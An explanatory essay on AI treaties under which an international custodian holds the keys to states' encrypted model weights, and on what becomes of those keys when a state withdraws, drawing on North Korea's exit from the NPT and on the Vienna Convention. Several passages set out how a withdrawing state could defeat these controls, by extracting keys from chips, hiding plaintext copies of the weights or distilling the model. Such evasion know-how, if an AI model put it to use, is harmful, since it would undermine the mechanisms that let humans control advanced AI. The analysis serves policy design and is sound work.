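# Treaty withdrawal and the fate of AI model keys held by an international custodian

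## How key custody works and what withdrawal changes

Key custody is a proposed way for states to limit advanced AI by agreement. A state that joins keeps its most capable AI models in its own data centres, but only in encrypted form, and an international custodian holds the keys that make them usable. This gives the other members more assurance than the state's promise alone, without requiring the state to hand its models to anyone.

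Withdrawal is the hard case for key custody. Suppose a government has an encrypted model on its own servers, in a building guarded by its own soldiers, while the custodian keeps the key in another country. The government then tells the other members that it is withdrawing, which starts a notice period before the withdrawal takes legal effect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months. When the period ends, the state still has the servers and the encrypted model, and the custodian still has the key, but the state is no longer a party to the treaty that governed them both. How soon the state returns to unrestricted AI may depend on whether the custodian hands over the key, keeps it or erases it.

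No AI treaty with key custody exists as of December 2026. Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined it and promised shutdown mechanisms, while the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

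Researchers have gone further than diplomats, though mostly on the restrictions themselves. Finke observes that how such agreements end has received little attention. Some writers imagine signatories holding the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt another's development by withholding a key. Finke instead analyses exit in a more pessimistic scenario, where no signatory has such power.

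### Weights, keys and plaintext copies

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. For the largest models the file reaches terabytes, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this size may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect. Little else hinders copying, because someone with access to the weights faces none of the physical limits that apply to uranium or plutonium.

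Encryption scrambles the file of weights with a key, which is a number far smaller than the file. Keys are commonly 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so a key that fits on one line of print can control access to terabytes of weights. The number of possible keys of that length is roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, too many for anyone to try them all. To use the weights, a state without the key must obtain it, find a flaw in the encryption, or find an unencrypted (plaintext) copy, which runs without a key.

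Many of the designs below use public-key cryptography, in which each party has a public key and a private key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. A state could therefore encrypt a model so that only the custodian could decrypt it, without the custodian ever sending a secret into the country.

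Encryption protects a stored model better than a running one. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights must be decrypted during use, which leaves them exposed unless specialised hardware protects them. Much therefore depends on where the decryption happens and who controls the machine.

### Encrypting a finished model

In the simplest design, custody begins after the state has trained its model in the ordinary way. The custodian brings in a device that generates a key and encrypts the weights. The state keeps the encrypted file, and the custodian takes the key away. The state then erases the plaintext weights from its servers and backups while inspectors watch. If the members later agree that the state may use the model, the custodian supplies the key.

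If the state's own computers generated the 32-byte key, the state could keep a copy. Public-key cryptography does not prevent this by itself, because in practice a computer encrypts a large file with an ordinary key and uses the public key only to encrypt that small key. The computer encrypting the file therefore briefly holds the small key in its memory.

Erasure is the weak step. Before encryption, the weights sat on thousands of chips, in several backups and perhaps on an engineer's spare drive. Inspectors can confirm that the state deleted the copies they found, but they cannot prove that no other copy exists.

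Once the custodian releases the key for any approved use, the state can decrypt the whole model file and store the result. If the state keeps a decrypted copy, the custodian can no longer control its use of the model by withholding the key.

### Model locking

Model locking is meant to eliminate the plaintext stage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one part of a plan to halt the largest training runs worldwide, drawing on work by Petrie and colleagues.

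Chip makers would fit each AI chip with a secure processor that controls all data entering or leaving it. A large model is split across many chips during training, and the secure processors would encrypt each piece before it left its chip. Engineers could still train and test the model on that hardware, but the file they took away at the end would be unreadable outside authorised machines. To release the model more widely, they would need a decryption key from an oversight body, which would first assess the model's risks.

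Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a central or multilateral body issue these keys, and name a national regulator, a treaty organisation and a consortium of safety evaluators as candidates. They also mention protocols under which several parties must jointly authorise a release. Governments would have to require the locking chips for large or high-risk training, and auditors would visit training sites to confirm that developers were using them.

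They concede that locking has a large limitation because it does not stop misuse by the developer itself, which can run the model internally on the chips it already has. They describe locking as a tool to delay or gate deployment and would pair it with limits on computing power. That gap may be tolerable for a company under a national regulator. But in a treaty, the developer is the state or a firm within its reach, and the authorised chips are on the state's territory. Nothing in the locking scheme switches those chips off after withdrawal. The state could not move the model to new hardware or replace chips that fail, so locking would limit growth in the model's use more than existing use.

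Al Ramiah and colleagues also allow for a stricter variant, in which only chips held by the oversight body can decrypt a finished model. A state that left would then have the model file but no machine that could decrypt it. However, the custodian would have to run a data centre as well as a key store. Another remedy is to control the state's chips directly, for instance with a flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a proposed tamper-resistant processor that would enforce agreed rules on an AI chip.

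No one has built model locking at this scale. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect it to need one to five years of research, citing Scher and Thiergart. But Scher and Thiergart's estimate appears to be for a different measure, securing a data centre so well that weights never leave it, so it is weak evidence about when locking chips might exist.

### Tying the weights to hardware

Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme, related to model locking, in which no custodian holds the key. Each chip has its own private key, and the developer encrypts the weights to the public keys of chosen chips, so only those chips can run the model. Inspectors who know where those chips are also know where the model can run. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the scheme would survive physical attack, in which someone opens a chip and extracts its private key, unless makers harden the chips substantially. A state leaving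 the treaty could attempt such an attack, since it would have the chips, well-equipped laboratories and as much time as it liked.

Scher and Thiergart also sketch a scheme that would require an outsider's participation every time the model runs. An internationally monitored data centre would compute a small but crucial part of the model, such as a single layer, and the state's own machines would do the rest. For custody purposes, the data centre would have to be outside the state's territory, since a leaving state could seize one within it. Withdrawal would then cut the state off from a working model even if it had been using the model for years. The state's obvious response would be to train a substitute for the missing layer, and Scher and Thiergart say the scheme requires that this be very difficult. They estimate that the scheme would take one to five years to develop.

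The secure weight module is a more ambitious device. Gekker and colleagues describe a sealed unit that stores the weights and does all the computing on them. It has no operating system, accepts only a narrow set of requests, and returns answers without releasing the weights. If someone tried to break in, the unit would detect the attempt and wipe itself.

Gekker and colleagues think the full module is several years from production, and they report that leading firms estimate it would take 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance that could withstand attacks by a state. They treat who generates, holds and replaces the keys as a policy question that needs an early answer. The vendor does this by default in today's secure hardware, so under an international agreement the job would default to a company in one member's jurisdiction.

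Even if the module were perfect, a state that could question the model freely while it was a member could train a second model, which would need no key, to imitate the answers. This technique is known as distillation.

Current chips fall well short of these designs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable state attackers, calls for chips that decrypt data only inside themselves and encrypt it again before it leaves. It finds that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial makers leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. The target for the whole standard is 2028 or 2029. A custodian would also have a harder task, because it would have to treat the owner of the building as the likely attacker, whereas under the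 standard the owner is on the defenders' side.

A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler and may be available sooner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a project to have one ready for use within one to three years. It would reveal whether someone had opened it, which would be valuable while inspections continue. A state that has left the agreement and sent the inspectors home has little reason to worry about a broken seal, so after withdrawal the hardware has to resist intrusion or erase its secrets.

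### Splitting the key

An international custodian would probably avoid leaving a whole key with one official or government. Threshold sharing splits a key into n shares. Any m of them can rebuild the key, and fewer than m reveal nothing about it. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five governments might hold one share each, and any three of them could restore the key.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It rests on the fact that three points fix a parabola and two do not. Take a toy key, the number 9, and do all arithmetic modulo 17, which means dividing by 17 and keeping the remainder. Pick two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and form

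f(x) = 9 + 4x + 2x².

The key is f(0), and the five shares, f(1) to f(5), are 15, 8, 5, 6 and 11. The first three holders can recover the key because every parabola satisfies f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). Their shares give 45 − 24 + 5 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 17, so the key is 9.

Suppose only the first two holders cooperate. They can work out that the key is 21 + f(3), but f(3) could be anything from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different key. All 17 keys remain equally possible, so they know no more about the key than an outsider does. Real schemes work the same way with far larger numbers.

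If n − m + 1 holders erase their shares, only m − 1 remain, one fewer than the m needed to reconstruct the key, so the key is destroyed. With five shares and a threshold of three, this takes 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 erasures and leaves two shares. The same three holders could also block a release by refusing to take part, but they could change their minds later.

| Scheme | Holders needed to return the key | Holders able to block its return or destroy it |
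|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

The choice of threshold can therefore matter as much as the wording of an exit clause. Under 2-of-5, a leaving state gets its key back if two of the holders are friendly to it, whatever the treaty requires. One hostile member can make the model of a state that has not left unusable under 5-of-5. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes similar unanimous control for training, where chips would start a frontier run only after every party had approved it cryptographically.

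All of this assumes that the holders kept no copies of their shares and that nobody assembled the whole key and saved it. A share is as easy to copy as any other short number. A state that suspects the others of keeping its key after its supposed destruction would have no way to confirm or rule that out.

### Return, hold and destroy

An agreement can give the custodian one of three instructions about a withdrawing state's key. Under a return rule, the custodian gives the key back when the withdrawal takes effect. The next day, the state can decrypt its file, load the weights onto its chips and run the model without anyone's consent.

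Under a hold rule, the custodian keeps the key after a state withdraws. The state is left with terabytes of data that it can't read but might be able to read later. It could rejoin the treaty, bargain for the key, persuade enough holders of key shares to cooperate, or steal their shares. Keeping the key therefore gives the custodian bargaining power but also makes it a target.

Under a destroy rule, the custodian erases the key, or enough shares of it that the key can't be reconstructed. The encrypted file is then useless to everyone, including a later government that wants to rejoin the agreement. The state loses the model, and Gekker and colleagues estimate that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A government that foresees this loss has an obvious motive to hide a copy before it joins.

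*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises a similar problem with resources that the United States would place in escrow to back a promise of restraint in AI. It is unclear when the United States should get them back, and a repayment schedule tied to dates or AI milestones may not make the promise credible. Whoever controls the escrow might be able to destroy the resources, and a country with powerful AI might be able to steal them back. Keys have one advantage for the custodian over such resources, because they have no use except to open the model.

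The effect of each rule shows up in the state's breakout time, which is the time it needs, from the moment it stops complying, to obtain the restricted capability. The state will take whichever route is quickest, so

breakout time = min(T_key, T_hardware, T_copy, T_retrain),

where the four terms are the times it would take to get the key, to break the protective hardware, to bring out a hidden plaintext copy, and to train a comparable model again. A return rule brings T_key down to whatever remains of the notice period. A hold rule makes it uncertain. A destroy rule removes that route and leaves the other three as they were. If a hidden copy exists, breakout takes perhaps a few days under any of the rules. If none exists, the hardware holds and retraining would take a year, destruction buys the other members a year.

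A state can also begin preparing a new training run, or an attack on the hardware, well before it legally leaves, on the day it gives notice or earlier. Finke recommends four months' notice for a different reason. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that is starting to build one. Such short notice protects the departing state, but combined with a return rule, it would give the remaining members at most four months' warning.

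## North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which no state had left before. Most members promise never to make nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These members may still produce plutonium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, so they can lawfully possess much of what they would need for a weapon.

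At Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, North Korea had about 8,000 used fuel rods containing plutonium, which the IAEA had monitored with seals and cameras for eight years. A state that left an AI treaty with its encrypted models still in its own buildings would be in a similar position, with the large difference that an international custodian would hold the keys needed to decrypt them.

### Article X

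Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to all other parties and the UN Security Council, and the notice must state those events.

Each party to the NPT decides for itself whether it has grounds to withdraw. Joyner (2012) counts the NPT among the treaties whose parties have explicitly agreed that each may end its obligations unilaterally. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, likewise considered it irrelevant whether North Korea's complaints about the United States were objectively true. He added that customary law arguably obliges a state to judge its interests in good faith, but the treaty does not assign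 anyone to check whether it has done so.

Bunn and Rhinelander argue in *NPT Withdrawal* for a narrower right to withdraw, based on how the clause was drafted. American and Soviet negotiators took most of its wording from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, which a party could leave simply by notifying the others. In 1967 they added the requirements to notify the Security Council and to state reasons. Brazil objected that these additions would restrict withdrawal. The Soviet delegate agreed that they would, but defended them by citing the Council's responsibility for international peace. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it.

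Article X does not make withdrawal depend on the Security Council's approval. If the Council does nothing, the three-month notice period ends and the state is free to leave. The drafting history shows that the drafters wanted the Council to have time and information, but the Council's power to stop a state comes from the UN Charter, which allows it to act against threats to peace whether or not the state is still in a treaty.

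### The 1993 notice

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. According to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003), the country joined grudgingly, because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of help with nuclear research. Its separate safeguards agreement, which allowed IAEA inspections, came into force only in April 1992.

North Korea declared its nuclear material in May 1992, but the samples inspectors then took did not match the declaration. According to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011), the agency concluded that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two sites where it suspected there was nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites.

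On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing a US-South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's demand for access. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the treaty's depositaries (the governments that keep its official records), doubted that these were extraordinary events under Article X. In a statement, they urged North Korea to retract the notice, but they did not claim that they could reject it. *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General* (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993) passed the statement on to other governments.

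The withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. By then, 91 days of the 92-day notice period had passed.

The two sides disagreed at once about what the suspension meant. The IAEA held that the safeguards agreement was fully in force. North Korea said that it now had a "unique status" and had to give inspectors only enough access to keep their monitoring going. According to KCNA (2003), the state news agency, the inspections North Korea accepted in May and August 1993 were visits to change the tapes and batteries in the IAEA's equipment.

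### Eight years under seal

In May 1994 North Korea began to unload the fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The used fuel contained plutonium, and North Korea had a reprocessing plant on the same site that could separate it chemically. North Korea did not allow measurements that would have shown the history of the reactor core and might have revealed whether it had taken plutonium from earlier fuel. The last rods came out on 21 June.

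Former US President Jimmy Carter visited that month and defused the crisis. On 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and three related facilities, and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange for power reactors of a different type, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, and would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first of them was ready. The used rods stayed at Yongbyon.

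The Mail & Guardian's *The core of Korea's nuclear threat* (2002) describes how inspectors guarded the rods. Every day two scientists, one Chinese and one Egyptian, checked that no one had broken the seals overnight. They ran the camera footage through software that checks for doctored images, then looked down into the cooling pools at the hundreds of silver canisters that held the rods. Anyone could cut a seal in seconds, so the seals served only to show whether someone had.

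The arrangement was flimsy but lasted a long time. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously from May 1994 to December 2002, and Bunn and Rhinelander credit the Agreed Framework with freezing the plutonium programme for nearly a decade. The rods were still in the pond when the freeze ended. North Korea could have broken the seals in any of those years, so much of their effect must have come from what it expected to gain by leaving them intact, above all the fuel oil and the reactors.

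The seals had no effect on material the IAEA did not know about. During the freeze North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples or make certain measurements, and the agency never established how much plutonium the country had produced before 1992. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a separate programme to enrich uranium, which would provide a second route to a bomb without using the rods. Du Preez and Potter note that the officials later denied having said so. A custodian of AI keys would likewise not know about a copy of the weights that the state had never declared, or a new model trained elsewhere.

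### December 2002

After the American accusation, the consortium that supplied the fuel oil suspended deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. It said it would remove them itself if the agency was slow.

In the letters that followed, North Korea argued that the freeze was part of its bargain with the United States and did not concern the IAEA. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, replied that the safeguards agreement also required monitoring at these sites, whatever happened to that bargain. He asked for time to work out which seals could come off and which had to stay.

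The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how North Korea ended the agency's monitoring before it left the treaty. On 21 December the North Koreans cut most of the seals at the reactor and disabled surveillance equipment. The next day they cut every seal at the cooling pond, where the agency counted over 8,000 fuel rods. On 23 and 24 December they went on to the fuel fabrication plant and the reprocessing plant, which contained a small amount of separated plutonium. They ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and the last two left on 31 December.

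The seals worked well as an alarm, but the alarm did not keep the rods in the pond. The inspectors at Yongbyon told ElBaradei on the day the first seals were cut, and within ten days he had sent the IAEA's Board a full report. In it he said that the agency could no longer verify that North Korea was not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

North Korea broke the inspection arrangement before it withdrew from the NPT. When the last inspectors left, ten days before it announced its withdrawal, North Korea still maintained that it had suspended its departure from the treaty. An AI treaty that regulated keys only after a lawful exit would therefore miss a case like this one.

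### One day of notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared that its withdrawal would take effect automatically and immediately. Its ambassador to the UN gave the effective date as 11 January, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2003). The government regarded this as completing the withdrawal it had announced in 1993. It had already served all but one day of the three months' notice, and it was now ending what it called a moratorium.

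This argument has some merit. Article X has no rule about suspending a notice of withdrawal, so nothing in the text makes a suspended notice lapse. The United States had agreed to a joint statement that described the suspension as North Korea's own decision and set no time limit on it. KCNA also quoted an American official who had expressed understanding of North Korea's unique status in December 1993. That quotation proves less than KCNA wanted, since a government can accept that another state is in an unusual position without accepting that its notice remains valid for ten years.

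The reasons North Korea gave in 2003 are also hard to reconcile with its claim that its 1993 notice was still running. In its letter to the other parties, it complained that the United States had included it in an "axis of evil" and had adopted a policy of pre-emptive attack, both well after 1993. The 1993 notice was based on a military exercise and a dispute over inspections. If North Korea was leaving because of the later events, Article X required a new notice and another three months.

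The notice period is meant to give the other parties and the Security Council time to respond. If a state could suspend its notice with one day left and resume it later, it could leave at any later time with almost no warning. This seems the strongest argument against North Korea's reading. ElBaradei took the same position on the day of the announcement, insisting in remarks collected in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10* that a withdrawal takes three months.

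Kirgis pointed out that Article X words the three months' notice as a promise by the departing state, not as a condition of departure, so North Korea might have broken its promise and still have left. In theory, any state that could show harm from the short notice could then claim reparation. Kirgis also considered whether the withdrawal took effect only after three months, and thought that uncertain too.

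The disagreement about the single day soon lost most of its practical importance. By 10 April 2003, three months had passed since the new announcement, and du Preez and Potter called this the generally held date of the withdrawal. Anyone who thinks North Korea remained a member after that has to argue that its announcement was entirely invalid. VOA reported in April 2003 that Japan still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because North Korea had not followed the proper procedure.

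### Why its status is unsettled

No court or permanent body is responsible for deciding which states belong to the NPT. The IAEA is not a party to the treaty and says it cannot determine any state's membership. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, neither the parties, nor the depositaries, nor the Security Council issued an agreed statement on North Korea's withdrawal.

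Whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT has legal consequences, because its safeguards agreement lasts only as long as it is a party. ElBaradei told the IAEA's Board that if North Korea was still a party, it had to declare all its nuclear material and the agency had to resume checking it. If it had left, he explained, a 1977 agreement applied instead, which covered a research reactor and a small experimental assembly but not the reactor and reprocessing plant that mattered. In 2008 he was still waiting for the treaty's parties to tell him whether North Korea was one of them.

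The UN's usage was inconsistent on whether North Korea had left the treaty. Its disarmament department did not list North Korea as a party, and in July 2006 the Security Council urged it to "return" to the treaty, implying that it had left. Yet governments also continued to refer to its obligations under the NPT. Opinio Juris' *Did North Korea’s Nuclear Test Violate International Law?* (2006) called this a policy of "ambiguous nonrecognition" and found it more political than legal.

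The remaining members have reasons to avoid deciding whether North Korea has left the treaty. If they agree that it has, they accept that a state can break its safeguards agreement, keep the plutonium and no longer be bound by the treaty. If they insist that it is still a member, they have to explain how a withdrawal can be void when Article X lets each state judge its own interests, a freedom many of them probably want to keep. China and Russia also opposed any formal discussion among the parties in 2003. The International Peace Institute (2010) listed North Korea's status among the issues for that year's review conference, and a working paper for the NPT Review Conference (2015) still called for the parties to seek consensus on withdrawal. Ford, writing in the 2020s, found that the issue had "languished".

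### The Security Council

The notice to the Security Council was supposed to be Article X's check on withdrawal. In 1993 the Council had most of the three-month notice period in which to act, and a formal IAEA finding that North Korea was violating its safeguards agreement. On 11 May it adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with the agreement but did not order it to do either. Bunn and Rhinelander report that the four permanent members other than China, and a majority of the rest of the Council, seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons. China refused, and as a permanent member it could veto any such resolution.

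In 2003 the Council did less. Its president circulated North Korea's letter and told reporters that members had not yet discussed it, according to UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003). North Korea's ambassador warned that his country would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Council on 12 February, but the Council did not take it up until a closed meeting on 9 April, one day before the three-month notice period ended. It issued no statement of its own, because China had blocked a critical text the day before, saying the text would complicate diplomacy. The Council's president told the press that members were concerned and would follow developments. Du Preez and Potter add that the United States had helped put the matter on the agenda but then did not press for action.

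North Korea meanwhile restarted its reactor at Yongbyon, and in early 2003 American satellites detected trucks moving fuel rods there. In *Getting Back to Go*, Wolfsthal (2003) considered whether the trucks were taking used rods to the reprocessing plant, fresh rods to the reactor, or both. With the inspectors gone, nobody outside the country could measure how much plutonium it was separating, but by 2005 North Korea had declared several times that it was making weapons from the plutonium. In September 2005, at talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, it promised to give up its weapons and rejoin the NPT at an early date.

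On 9 October 2006 North Korea announced that it had tested a nuclear device. Five days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions, demanded that North Korea return to the NPT, and required it to abandon its nuclear weapons verifiably and irreversibly. The resolution also required North Korea to meet the obligations of NPT parties. Because that duty rested on the UN Charter, the Council did not have to decide whether North Korea was still a party. The resolution came three years and nine months after the withdrawal, and North Korea tested again in 2009.

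Before that second test, North Korea had let inspectors seal Yongbyon again, after shutting it down in July 2007 under a new agreement. In April 2009, after the Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea ended all cooperation. This time the inspectors removed the seals themselves, and they left the country the next day. The second round of monitoring had lasted 21 months.

### Fuel rods and keys

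The IAEA's seals could show that the rods had been removed but could not prevent it, because the rods were on North Korean soil. If the key to an AI model were held abroad, a government that expelled the custodian's inspectors and destroyed every camera in its data centre would still be unable to read the model file.

This advantage depends on the key being abroad. If the key were in a sealed device in the state's own data centre, or if the model were already running there in decrypted form, the custodian would be in much the same position as the inspectors at Yongbyon, able to see what the state was doing but not to stop it.

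Disagreement among the other states would also have a different effect under a hold rule. North Korea had the rods, so the others had to act together to stop it, and China alone could prevent them. Under a hold rule, the leaving state would need the others to act. If the holders of a 3-of-5 key could not agree, the key would stay where it was, so the kind of deadlock that helped North Korea in the Council in 2003 would work against the leaving state.

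A return rule would give up much of this advantage, and it would turn any dispute about the withdrawal into a dispute about the key. Suppose a custodian had to return North Korea's key on the day its withdrawal took effect. It is disputed whether that happened on 11 January 2003, on 10 April 2003 or not at all. The IAEA could leave the question unresolved because it had nothing to return. A custodian would have to take a side, since keeping the key would treat the state as still bound by the treaty and returning it would treat the state as free of it. An AI treaty would therefore need to name who decides whether a withdrawal is valid and say where the key stays in the meantime. It should also provide that a notice of withdrawal lapses if it is suspended. Otherwise a state could serve all but one day of the four-month notice period that Finke recommends, suspend its notice, and leave years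 later with a day's warning.

Once the state has the key, events would move much faster than they did at Yongbyon. Nearly three years and ten months passed between the cutting of the seals on the spent fuel pond and North Korea's first nuclear test. Some of that delay was probably a political choice, so it is a poor measure of how long the technical work took. But North Korea had to separate the plutonium and build a working device, and a state with its key back would have no comparable work to do.

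North Korea also had a strong claim to the rods. They came from a reactor it had copied from a published British design, and their uranium was probably from its own mines. Later proposals would make a state that leaves the treaty return what others had supplied. Such a rule would have recovered little at Yongbyon, and it would recover just as little from a state that had trained its own model.

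## Obligations that outlast withdrawal

If an AI treaty had no rule about a withdrawing state's key, lawyers on both sides would turn to the general law of treaties. Most of that law is in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980). China and Russia are parties. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, although American officials accept much of it as customary law.

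Most of the relevant rules are defaults that the treaty can override, so they matter most when the drafters have left something out.

### When a state may leave

Under Article 54, a state may withdraw as the treaty's provisions allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice, three times what Finke recommends. Drafters who wanted to make exit difficult could omit the exit clause, but a government that fears being trapped may then not join, and one that leaves anyway will do so while its right to leave is in dispute.

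Article 60 deals with material breach, which means violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, or repudiating the treaty in a way the convention does not permit. If a member expels the inspectors and demands its key, the other members may suspend the treaty in their relations with that state, including any promise to return the key. They must all agree, so one sympathetic government can prevent the suspension. Article 60 also lets any innocent party suspend the treaty for itself when a breach radically changes every party's position, as cheating on an arms limit usually would. This frees the innocent party from its own limits on AI but does not settle what the custodian should do with the offender's key.

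A state might also plead that circumstances have changed. Article 62 accepts this only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. Finke thinks the most likely case in AI is that a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. The plea would probably fail, because governments negotiating limits on AI would discuss outsiders constantly and could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen one catching up. The International Court of Justice applied the rule strictly in 1997, when it rejected Hungary's plea to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. The court found that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen.

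A state making such a plea must notify the other parties of its reasons and normally wait three months. If any party objects, they must all seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side may ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. The custodian could therefore hold a key for well over a year without agreed instructions about it.

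### Whether a deposited key stays deposited

Article 70 is the provision most relevant to the key. A state that withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty, but its withdrawal does not affect any "right, obligation or legal situation" that carrying out the treaty had already created. Whether the custodian may keep the key depends on whether the deposit counts as continuing performance of the treaty or as a legal situation that performance had already created.

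A custodian that wanted to keep the key would argue that the state completed the deposit while it was a member. A state that pays a sum required by a treaty does not get the money back by withdrawing five years later. The custodian could also point to Article 69, on treaties that were invalid from the start, which allows a party to require the others to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed without the treaty. Article 70, which covers withdrawal, contains no such right, and the custodian could argue that the drafters would have included one if they had wanted withdrawal to undo what the parties had already done.

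The leaving state would reply that keeping the key on deposit is a continuing obligation, like admitting inspectors, and that withdrawal ends it. It could also rely on the other half of Article 70. If the deposit created a legal situation, that situation was one party looking after another's property, which normally carries a duty to give the property back. Preserving the situation would then preserve the duty to return the key.

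The state seems to have the better argument if the treaty describes the arrangement only as custody. If the treaty describes a permanent surrender of control, or gives the other members rights over the key, the custodian has the better argument. But Article 70 gives the state no means of getting the key out of a vault in another country, so the key stays there while the law is uncertain. Without an exit rule for keys, an AI treaty would in practice let the custodian keep a withdrawing state's key and leave the state with a legal grievance.

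Destroying the key after withdrawal would be harder to defend because neither side's argument supports it. A custodian that erased the key would end the legal situation that Article 70 preserves. Erasure would be easier to defend if the treaty required it during the notice period, while the state was still a member. But Article 68 lets a state revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect, so a state that changed its mind in the third month would still be a member, without a usable model. The remedy is an express clause empowering the custodian to destroy the key on or after the day of withdrawal. Article 70 allows this because it applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise.

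Article 70 still leaves two gaps. First, it protects only states, but private companies train most frontier models. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention, explained in 1966 that the article does not concern the vested interests of individuals. A company whose key the custodian held would have to rely on national law or an investment treaty. Second, the custodian may be an international organisation with its own agreement with each state, like the IAEA. States drew up a sister convention for such agreements in 1986, and it includes a section on the consequences of termination (NUS Centre for International Law, 2019). Too few states have ratified it for it to enter into force, so a custodian would do better to set out those consequences in its own agreements.

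### Safeguards that end and safeguards that stay

The nuclear trade is the closest model, because exporters have had to decide what happens to fuel and reactors when the buyer leaves the NPT. The IAEA's two main kinds of safeguards agreement treat withdrawal in opposite ways.

INFCIRC/153 is the standard safeguards agreement for NPT members without nuclear weapons. It covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, wherever it came from, and lasts only as long as the state is a party to the NPT. A valid withdrawal therefore ends the inspectors' rights on the same day, even over a reactor that another country supplied the year before on the understanding that it would be inspected.

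INFCIRC/66, which dates from the 1960s, attaches safeguards to particular items, such as one reactor or one shipment of fuel, and to any plutonium the item produces. Since the 1970s, the IAEA's practice has been to make agreements under it last as long as the items are in use, whatever treaties the state joins or leaves. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, have such agreements. When a state with one joins the NPT, the IAEA normally suspends the agreement, which can revive if the state leaves. North Korea's 1977 agreement was of this type.

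If an agreement between a state and a key custodian followed INFCIRC/153, the custodian's authority would end when the state left the treaty, and the state would immediately have a strong claim to its key. If it followed INFCIRC/66, custody would attach to each encrypted model and last as long as the model file existed. But custody of this kind would not cover a model that the state trained after leaving, just as item-based safeguards do not cover a reactor that the state builds for itself.

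The Vienna Group of Ten, made up mostly of European states along with Australia, Canada and New Zealand, wants the NPT's members to agree that safeguards continue after a state withdraws. In a May 2024 working paper, it proposed that all nuclear material, equipment and technology a state acquired for peaceful use while a member should remain under IAEA safeguards or "fallback safeguards", which take over when the main arrangement ends. The group also borrowed the wording of Article 70 to propose that withdrawal should not affect obligations created through carrying out the treaty, including those on safeguards.

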